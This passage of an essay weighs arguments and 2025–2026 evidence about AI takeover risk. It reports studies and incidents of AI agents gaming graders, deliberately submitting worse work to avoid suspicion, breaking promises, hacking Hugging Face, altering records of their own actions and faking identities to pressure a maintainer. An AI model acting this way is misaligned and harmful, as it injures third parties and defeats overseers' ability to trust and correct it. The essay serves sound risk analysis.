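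Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can make a risk look too small. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the total. Two steps at 90 per cent each give 81 per cent, while six give 53. People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. The fifth step assumes that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and existing safeguards have failed, which should make the worst outcome seem more likely than it does today. Carlsmith treats his result as a lower bound because a catastrophe might happen in some way that skips a step. He checked it with a three-step version and again got about 5 per cent, but admitted that he was used to his original numbers by then.

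*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a different objection. Carlsmith estimates whether the world will avoid catastrophe, but the real aim is to reach a point where catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. With that aim, multiplying probabilities can make safety look unlikely instead of catastrophe. If reaching safety requires five things to go right, and each has an 80 per cent chance, the probability of safety is only 33 per cent. Soares has similarly objected that disaster may have many possible routes instead of one long chain.

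Sceptics argue from the same chain that disaster is very unlikely, because it depends on so many "ifs". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that AI already does harm and will do more as it improves. But present harm doesn't show that each step towards a takeover is likely. A better answer is that even a long chain can leave a risk worth worrying about, and 5 per cent would be a very high chance of losing everything.

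Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty is hard to fit into such a calculation. They assume that somebody builds superintelligence, which removes the first step. For the other five to multiply to 95 per cent, their probabilities would need to average about 99 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the steps are not independent, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals makes the rest almost inevitable. In that case the conclusion depends almost entirely on how confident anyone can be that training will fail, and the evidence for the third premise is too weak to support 99 per cent.

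Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) distrust such numbers altogether. For *AI going rogue?*, they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found through a search in September 2024. Calculated probabilities were very common, and the reviewers think the figures make speculation look objective and lend authority to whoever produces them. They also found that many authors linked the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, usually without explaining how that would happen. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics.

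The last criticism is the most useful, because an AI that needs new data centres can't grow faster than people can build and power them, and a financial crash or a war over chips could change every date in a forecast. But Bareis and colleagues reviewed only papers in two academic databases, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their objections fit some versions of the argument better than others. Carlsmith's version doesn't depend on consciousness, and he discusses factories, computing power and human labour in some detail. His total of 5 per cent does look more precise than it is, as he acknowledges.

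### Losing control bit by bit

People could also lose control without any machine seizing it. Suppose a bank lets an AI recommend which customers should get loans. At first its staff check every case, then only the unusual ones, and after some years nobody there knows how to assess a loan application. Banks that insist on human judgement are slower and lose business. If much the same happens in companies, courts, armies and governments, people may keep their official positions but have little influence over decisions.

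Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call dangers of this sort systemic and stress that they don't require any single AI system to behave badly. These dangers include mass unemployment, power concentrated in a few hands, people losing skills because they rely on AI, and so much generated content that it is hard to tell what is true. Wiener similarly warned in 1964 against leaving decisions to machines out of laziness.

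This route to a takeover assumes much less than the five premises do. The machines must be good enough for people to prefer their decisions, but they don't have to seek power, so Thorstad's objections don't apply. Slow adoption wouldn't prevent it either, because people hand control to the machines by adopting them. Even Marcus considers the growing power of the AI companies highly dangerous.

The argument's weak point is the claim that the loss of control would be permanent. Modern societies already depend completely on electricity, but people still control the grid. Dependence becomes a takeover only if people can no longer change who or what makes the decisions. That could happen if they had lost the necessary skills, or if the few who benefited controlled the police and the army. But voters, courts and customers would have many chances to object before then, and it is hard to predict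 when objecting would stop working.

### Which premises depend on a date

Only the first premise involves a date, and only when someone sets a deadline. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live that long, and noted that his main arguments don't require AI to arrive in any particular period. If it were certain that developers could build the systems he describes by 2070, the first row of the table would rise from 65 to 100 per cent, and the total from about 5 to about 8 per cent. Distrust of timeline forecasts would likewise change only that row.

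The third and fifth premises depend less directly on time. Researchers who have fifty years to learn how to control an AI's goals are more likely to succeed than researchers who have five. Governments would also have longer to pass laws and secure their computers. A later arrival therefore lowers the risk as well as delaying it, if people use the time.

Brookings argued in July 2025 that there was still plenty of time, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. METR's finding about Anthropic came only sixteen months later. The same Brookings article repeated a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply that companies are already spending heavily to make AI more capable,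 so it is more like planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe there.

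## Tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Carlsmith had to argue mostly from theory, but researchers can now check some premises of the takeover argument against real systems. In 2026 AI probably sped up AI research a good deal, at least at one company. One model learned in training to work for its grader's approval. Hundreds of AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. But so far no AI system has shown that it can take control of anything important and keep it when people try to take it back.

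### Faster research at Anthropic

The evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into a single index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes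 its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. On that guess, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

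Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

A paper published in December 2025 compared the arguments of *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the evidence from 2023 to 2025. It found no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that people could not correct. It concluded that the danger was speculation, inflated by a financial bubble.

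The paper's view of self-improvement was reasonable when it came out. Its evidence ended about when the acceleration METR reported began, and some earlier results had suggested the opposite. METR had found that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, and new data suggesting that more recent models were speeding them up did not appear until METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

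The paper's finding may still be literally true, because AI can speed up research once without the acceleration continuing from one generation of models to the next. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But METR found no bottleneck holding progress back, and Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen signs that such contributions could come soon. The finding is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the possibility of continued acceleration.

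Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the findings are strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. The second claim depends on whether the feedback is strong enough even with fixed computing power, which is close to what Thorstad disputes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, and one year of growth at somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate is very little to extrapolate from.

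The finding also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She quotes a securities filing from the same week, in which Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

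### Working for the grader

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reported that leading models had behaved in ways consistent with scheming, or pretending to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The tests were controlled experiments, and it is hard to infer a model's goals from such tests. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers. A model whose goal is to score highly and a model whose goals match its developers' will act the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

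*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is working for its grader or for its users. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and office memos. In one copy's documents, a grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy used the style that the grader preferred in its documents, the model was working for the grader and not for the users.

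The researchers did not put the grader's preferences in the instructions because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please one particular party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run. Across 14 programming tests, later versions generally sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less between stages. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general.

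Programming style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

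| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had broken its promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it was given any documents. It became honest when its documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, although they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

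This is good evidence for a modest version of the third premise, that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend. It does not show that the publicly released o3 behaved this way, because the tested versions had no safety training and the tests were mostly about programming. A preference for high scores is also not the same as a desire for power. The drop from 87 to 9 per cent shows that such a model is fairly easy to steer as long as people control the grader.

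Reward-seeking becomes a problem when the grader makes mistakes or is absent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, adds that a reward-seeking model may also do well on safety tests, since those have graders too. Training it to behave better might then teach it only what graders look for.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents trying to get a good score on a test attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.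 About 700 took part in the attack, and the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and private records.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its problems are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given impossible problems looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the program worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on this check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in their answers.

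Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Yet of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain situations, which may partly explain this behaviour, but the investigators were not asked to determine the cause.

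About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its safeguards against hacking switched off for the tests.

The investigation relied partly on one of the models it was investigating, which was a weakness. Wijk and his two colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had AI agents running on that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the reading. They did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

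### Uncontrolled goals or poor security

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot. Melanie Mitchell argues that it was a failure of the company's ordinary security.

Plenty of evidence supports Mitchell's reading. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, turned off a safeguard and ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for days. It also had a warning on 4 July, when agents overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. The security investigation that followed led OpenAI to pause several tests and replace the system. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

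Poor security explains how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, but not why they tried, so their behavior is still a concern. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both readings are therefore partly right, but anyone who accepts Mitchell's still has to explain why hundreds of agents carried on with something they had described as out of bounds.

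The attack is also a real example of the fourth premise, that access and resources help with most goals. The agents got into another company's computers to get a better score, though nobody had made getting in a goal, much as Wiener's bottle factory would bankrupt its owner to make more bottles. But this is far from seeking enough power to disempower humanity, the step that Thorstad disputes.

Whether the agents were rogue depends on whether they also evaded correction. They worked hard to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain successful small trials of this. In the cases the investigators saw, the aim was always to fool the scoring program rather than people. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst examples, an agent misleadingly described a malicious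 change it had submitted. The agents were evading what they took to be oversight, but there is little sign that they were trying to escape human control for its own sake.

### Staying within bounds

Models have overstepped limits in other tests too. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic documented, in which a Claude model obtained the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also report that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

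Bot Mutiny reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, created fake identities during a British government test to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code, though the testers found no evidence of real-world harm.

In June, Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low". The fake identities show that a model with that rating may still break rules that matter to other people. They don't prove the rating wrong, since a model can misbehave in a test without being likely to cause a disaster.

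Good behaviour in a test can mislead too, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Højmark and his colleagues highlighted one example in which GPT-5.5 identified a conflict between a grader's criteria and the users' preferences, treated it as a test, and wrote the code the users preferred. A model's suspicion doesn't prove that it is behaving better as a result. OpenAI distinguishes models that merely reason about oversight from models that act more aligned because they recognise that their alignment is being tested. But when a suspicious model behaves well, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the suspicion is the reason.

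Good results for one model working alone may also be weak evidence of how large groups behave. On the message board in July, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others within hours. If agents copy each other, their lapses are not independent, and a test that runs them one at a time will miss this.

### Taking control and keeping it

The attack on Hugging Face ended with little resistance from the agents. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process shut them down. The next day, Hugging Face cut off the rest. Some of the remaining agents told the others that they had lost access, and one decided to wait for the service to recover. OpenAI later deactivated the research model.

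The agents had done what would take skilled human hackers a good deal of effort, but they depended throughout on computers that other people could switch off. Carlsmith thinks a takeover might involve steps such as earning money, winning political influence and securing a lasting place to run, and the agents did none of these. However, agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the outside investigators did not examine that part.

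The evidence therefore supports some premises much better than others. AI is helping to build more capable AI, training can produce goals that developers did not intend, and agents sometimes seize unauthorized access because it is useful. Each of these findings is partial, and each of the first two comes largely from one company. There is still no direct evidence for the fifth premise, that people would be unable to stop such a system, because people stopped every system described here. A far more capable system might be harder to stop, but these tests and incidents don't show how much harder.

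## What the cases share and what they imply for the risk

People have stopped every AI system described so far, so the claim that they could not stop a far more capable one is still a forecast. Critics reply that forecasts about AI have been failing for seventy years. Most of those forecasts were wrong about when machines would reach a given level of ability, so they give much less reason to doubt the risk of a takeover than critics suppose.

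### Mistakes that recur

The most common mistake was to treat success on a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence, the first of Mitchell's four fallacies. Simon did this with logic proofs, and the Dartmouth group did it too, though with better reasons than most. Armstrong and colleagues point out that its members had a long record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Computers could already do calculations that only very skilled people could manage, and nobody had yet noticed that understanding an English sentence would be harder for them. One warning sign was how little memory computers had. The IBM 701, which a member of the group had designed, had 73,728 bits, about nine kilobytes, and anyone who expected computers like that to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing is wasted.

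Sceptics made the opposite mistake of taking the failure of one method as proof that no method could work, as Bar-Hillel did with machine translation.

Many forecasts were also too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer might count, and so might a program that does well only on IQ tests. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, either, so nobody can check their calibration.

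The forecasts that people remember are not a fair sample. Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works consist of anecdotes, with each side listing a few old forecasts that support its view. Hardly anyone quotes J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist whose widely read 1960 paper Muehlhauser found. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners until then, for perhaps 15 years, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". The study group was also too optimistic, but Licklider's range is too wide to make a striking quotation.

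The histories Muehlhauser read also agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to realise how hard the problem was and to guard against optimistic predictions, so the field as a whole did not spend seventy years repeating Simon's prediction.

### What forecasters can measure now

In the 1960s nobody had a measured trend in what machines could do. Good had estimated what the parts of a brain would cost, and Simon had a few working programs. Moravec later had a reliable trend, but it measured computing power, and nobody knew how much ability a given amount of computing power would produce.

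Forecasters now have several trends to work with. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of the research-like tasks AI can complete on its own has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would grow from one minute to about 68 hours in seven years. Researchers have also found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it.

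These trends are much better evidence than Simon had, but they don't establish a date. Sarma and colleagues rate the trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates, as highly robust signals. They rate scaling laws as medium. They rate predictions of a specific year as low, because these have no track record and depend heavily on uncertain assumptions.

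People could also repeat the old mistake of inferring general ability from success at a narrow task, because a benchmark is a narrow task too. Scores on MMLU, for example, rose quickly, but when researchers removed one of the answer options from its questions, GPT-4 could guess the missing option 57 per cent of the time. This suggests that it may have seen some of the test in training. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence, since no model could have memorised a proof that didn't exist, but they show ability in only one kind of work.

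Another difference from the 1960s is that people now work to keep the trends going. Gordon Moore, who predicted the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, later called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Forecasts of AI progress may also help fulfil themselves by attracting money. That makes the trends more likely to continue while investors are confident, and to break if they lose confidence. Training data could also run short. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that, sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models will have used up the stock of good public text written by people.

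Critics can fairly say that today's forecasters may be wrong about the year. But these forecasters have far more evidence than Simon had about how fast machines are improving, so they are not necessarily as likely to be wrong as he was.

### Three probabilities

To see how much the failed forecasts should lower the estimated risk, it helps to divide the chance of a takeover by some date into three parts:

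P(catastrophe by the date) = P(someone builds a capable enough system by then) × P(it seeks control, given that it exists) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

This is a shorter version of Carlsmith's six-step calculation. It leaves out gradual loss of control in which no machine seeks power, and it assumes that a system built before the date also acts before then.

The table uses invented numbers for a period of twenty years, except in the third row, which covers sixty.

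| Reader's view | Someone builds it | It seeks control | It succeeds | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Past dates were too early, so halve the chance of arrival | 25% | 20% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Past dates were too early, but look sixty years ahead | 90% | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| The argument about motives is very weak | 50% | 1% | 50% | 0.25% |
| People would almost certainly stop it | 50% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |

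Missed dates mainly affect the first column of probabilities. They can justify halving the estimated risk over twenty years, but they lower it much less over sixty, because delayed machines can still arrive in that time. To get from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent on missed dates alone, a reader would have to cut the chance of arrival from 50 per cent to 2.5 per cent. The record doesn't justify so large a cut, especially as the scored forecasts since 2021 have mostly underestimated what AI could do.

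Thorstad and Marcus, the two readers who end up with a very low risk, each reject a specific step of the argument. Thorstad questions whether machines would want so much power, which belongs in the middle column, and Marcus questions how a machine would win, which belongs in the column to its right. These are better objections than the list of failed dates because they would still apply if superintelligence arrived next year.

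The chance that a system attempts a takeover and the chance that it succeeds also affect each other. A system that plans well would probably wait until it expected to win, so failed attempts by systems that plan poorly are weak evidence about how it would do. But the poor planners may well try first, which would give people a warning.

### When a forecaster's record counts

A poor forecasting record matters for all three probabilities when a reader is taking the forecaster's word for them. It weakens the forecaster's warnings, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. Suppose a reader puts the chance that a capable system seeks control at 2 per cent, and an expert puts it at 20. If the reader gives both views equal weight, the estimate becomes 11 per cent. If the reader then learns that the expert has wrongly predicted several dates, and cuts the expert's weight to a quarter, the estimate falls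 to 6.5 per cent. Ignoring the expert completely would only return it to the reader's original 2 per cent.

Readers can check the steps of an argument without trusting the person who makes it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest judging a non-expert's prediction without knowing who wrote it. If that isn't possible, they recommend imagining that it came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and seeing whether it becomes more or less convincing. Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast was badly wrong, but it is true, whoever says it, that a machine can do more towards most goals if nobody switches it off.

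Armstrong and colleagues also anticipated part of Thorstad's criticism of the claim that machines would seek power. They considered it almost certain that a system could develop such a drive without anyone programming it, but thought further assumptions were needed to show that it very likely would.

Another argument offered for the danger is that critics have often proposed easy ways to remove it, and each time its proponents have pointed out a flaw. This is a reason to be wary of quick solutions. But the people who found the flaws already believed in the danger, and objections such as Thorstad's are more careful than offhand suggestions at a conference.

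Most warnings combine argument with judgement. Readers can assess Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of why training may give a machine the wrong goals, but the conclusion that disaster is nearly certain relies much more on the pair's own judgement, so Yudkowsky's record of overconfidence is relevant there. AI researchers' expertise also covers only part of the question, since they know a lot about how training works but have no special knowledge of whether a machine could defeat an army.

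### Laplace's rule and seventy years of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession offers one way to calculate how much the absence of human-level AI so far should lower expectations of it. Laplace imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past n days. Under his rule, the chance that it rises tomorrow is (n + 1)/(n + 2), as if the record included two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

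*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI by counting every year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a trial. After 64 failures by 2020, the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

He then rejected this result, because the rule starts with a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. At the time of the Dartmouth workshop, it would have given AGI a 91 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, which is even more optimistic than Simon was. The figure also depends on the arbitrary length of each trial, falling to 83 per cent if a trial lasts two years and rising to 99 per cent if it lasts a month.

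Davidson instead chose a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/N, after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). He preferred an N of 300. With 70 failed years since 1956, the yearly chance has fallen only from 1/300 to 1/370.

The table shows the effect of 70 failures for different starting points. A first-year chance of 1/2 is Laplace's original rule.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year after 70 failures | Chance within the first ten years | Chance within the next ten years |
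|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/72 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years without AGI are a good reason to think that Simon was wrong to expect it quickly, but a poor reason to think that it is still far away. They are hardly any evidence against someone who expected a long search. A first-year chance of 1/300, for example, implies an even chance of success within 299 years, so 70 years of failure would not be very surprising. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5 per cent chance by 2036 must have been relying mainly on a belief that it would take hundreds or thousands of years from the start, but such a belief needs its own justification.

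The choice of N is the weakest part of the method. Davidson considered four sets of past cases:

- He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, and found that they took a median of 75 years. This suggested a first-year chance between 1/3,000 and 1/50, with a conservative estimate of 1/300.
- Scientists were trying to build perhaps ten world-changing technologies in 2020. Since few of these were likely to succeed within a decade, he put the chance for AGI below 1/100.
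- Technologies that transform work and society have been very rare in history, which suggested less than 1/130.
- Mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a chance of about 1/170 a year.

He called all four arguments fairly weak. For example, the list of achieved goals leaves out fields that failed, though he tried to allow for this. He also tried counting growth in research effort or computing power instead of years. Because both were growing fast, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4 per cent to 8 per cent using research effort and 15 per cent using computing power. Combining the methods gave 8 per cent, but he found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

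A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning for AGI, let alone a sensible probability, and called the approach useless. The objection is partly right, because each year's research builds on the last, so years are not independent trials. But Davidson tested some models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the yearly probabilities from those models were within a factor of two of his own. The method is also useful for the narrower purpose of showing that a long run of failures is weaker evidence than it feels.

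### Why direct evidence should count for more

Davidson asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since learned only how much research people were doing and whether AGI existed yet. Their estimate would depend on how much research had been done without producing AGI. He acknowledged that this method leaves out how close researchers are and how fast they are progressing, which some people consider the most important evidence.

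In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as people. As of late 2026 it raises that chance, because AI has solved famous mathematical problems and METR has found that AI is probably speeding up AI research.

Such evidence can easily outweigh the rule. With N at 300, seventy years of failure lower the chance of AGI in a ten-year period from 3.2 to 2.6 per cent, which cuts the odds by about a fifth. Suppose the progress of 2026 is ten times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as it is if AGI is further off. The odds then rise tenfold, and the chance goes from 2.6 to about 21 per cent. Nobody knows whether ten is the right number. A sceptic might prefer two, but that would still give about 5 per cent, which is more than the 3.2 per cent before the seventy years of failure.

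Direct evidence can lower the estimate too. If AI kept improving at mathematics for several years but still couldn't run a small business or manage a long project, that would be a much better argument that advanced AI will arrive late than Simon's predictions from 1960.

### Which past cases to compare with

Critics who argue from past failures also have to choose which failures to count, because the takeover warning resembles several groups of past cases and each group supports a different conclusion.

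Every dated forecast of human-level AI that has come due has failed. Armstrong and Sotala's collection included 15 that had come due by 2012, and Laplace's original rule of succession would give the next one a 1 in 17 chance of being right. But many of the forecasters knew one another or relied on the same trends, so the 15 failures are not independent evidence and are at most a reason to distrust the next date.

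Some predicted technologies did arrive, but late. A computer became the best chess player thirty years after Simon's deadline, and driverless taxis came years after car companies had promised them. The people who expected these soon were wrong, as were those who said they would never happen. If AI capable of a takeover belongs in this group, the danger is real but further off than predicted.

Failed prophecies of doom form a third group, and Mueller's list of them is the best known in this debate. In 2024 one defender of the AI warnings attacked a simpler version of the same argument, in which a critic says AI will be safe because people used to worry about coffee, which turned out to be fairly safe. A single false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everyone already knew, and it is no evidence at all if the critic went looking for it. To strengthen the argument, the critic would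 have to show that false alarms are more common than real dangers that people ignored, such as tobacco and lead in petrol.

The same writer admitted that people worried about AI make this mistake too. They like to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't make superintelligence more likely.

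This criticism is very effective against the coffee argument and less effective against Mueller, who has a long list and explains why alarmists keep finding new threats. It is hardly effective against Ball, who compares the warnings with other predictions from the same field. But neither Mueller nor Ball has counted the warnings that came true, so neither can say how often warnings of this kind are false.

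The last group consists of correct warnings, such as those from doctors about smoking and from scientists about global warming. These warnings drew on evidence of harm that had already begun, which the warning about AI takeover mostly lacks. People should have believed these experts sooner, but that is weak evidence that the experts warning about AI are right.

Track records can also make people more worried. In 2015 Matthews, then a journalist, went to a conference where many people discussed the dangers of AI, then wrote an article suggesting that they were wasting their time on a technology that didn't exist. He was doubtful partly because banks, insurers and most computer scientists seemed unconcerned. He now thinks he was badly wrong, and trusts the people who took AI seriously in 2015 much more than he did then. He still doubts some of their bolder forecasts, such as economic growth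 of 30 per cent a year, but no longer dismisses them.

His reasoning has the same weakness as the critics'. He chose a group that turned out to be right about how important AI would become, though he mentions the Extropians, futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. He now works for the successor to Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on the dangers of AI. Above all, the group was right about what AI would be able to do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament suggests that accuracy about capabilities is a poor guide to who is right about the danger.

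No single group of past cases is the correct comparison, and choosing only one largely determines the conclusion. Each group is more useful when applied to the part of the question it most resembles. Failed AI predictions and technologies that arrived late help estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Past warnings of harm help judge whether people exaggerate dangers in general. None of these cases helps much in judging whether training gives machines the goals their developers intended, which researchers can test directly.

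### What survivors can observe

Some critics argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction should start at zero, because that is the rate so far. But nobody could ever observe any other rate. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* discusses this problem in connection with a fear that experiments at a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. The Earth's long survival does not by itself show that such catastrophes are rare, because even if they had destroyed most planets, anyone asking how common they are would be living on a planet that had escaped.

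*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) measures this bias with a simple model. Suppose that a catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 planets, and that observers later exist on all of the planets it missed but on only 50 of those it struck. Observers then live on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, about 9 per cent, have the catastrophe in their past. The true rate was 50 per cent, so observers who estimate it from their own history are too low by a factor of 5.5. If nobody survives the catastrophe, no observers will find one in their planet's past.

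This is a sound reply to anyone who treats human survival as proof of safety, but it does not show that the risk is high. The bias also shrinks when more people survive. If observers existed on 250 of the 500 stricken planets instead of 50, they would underestimate the rate by a factor of only 1.5. Smaller disasters therefore leave a fairly reliable record, and so would a takeover that left people alive but powerless. If AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, or seized a government, people would be here to know about it. They have seen nothing worse than incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which is evidence about the systems built so far.

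The record is weaker evidence about superintelligence because nobody has built one, so humanity has not yet had to survive one.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* also proposes a way to avoid the bias. If natural catastrophes were very frequent, almost all intelligent civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours did, before a catastrophe could prevent them. Since ours arose late, such catastrophes are probably rare. This argument applies only to catastrophes unrelated to human activity, so it doesn't show that a rogue AI is unlikely.

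### Overconfidence in both directions

The critics' best remaining point is that people who make predictions about AI have nearly always been too sure of themselves. Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous predictions, some hopeful and some sceptical, and found that overconfidence was the only consistent trait of the people who made them. They asked future forecasters to be less certain.

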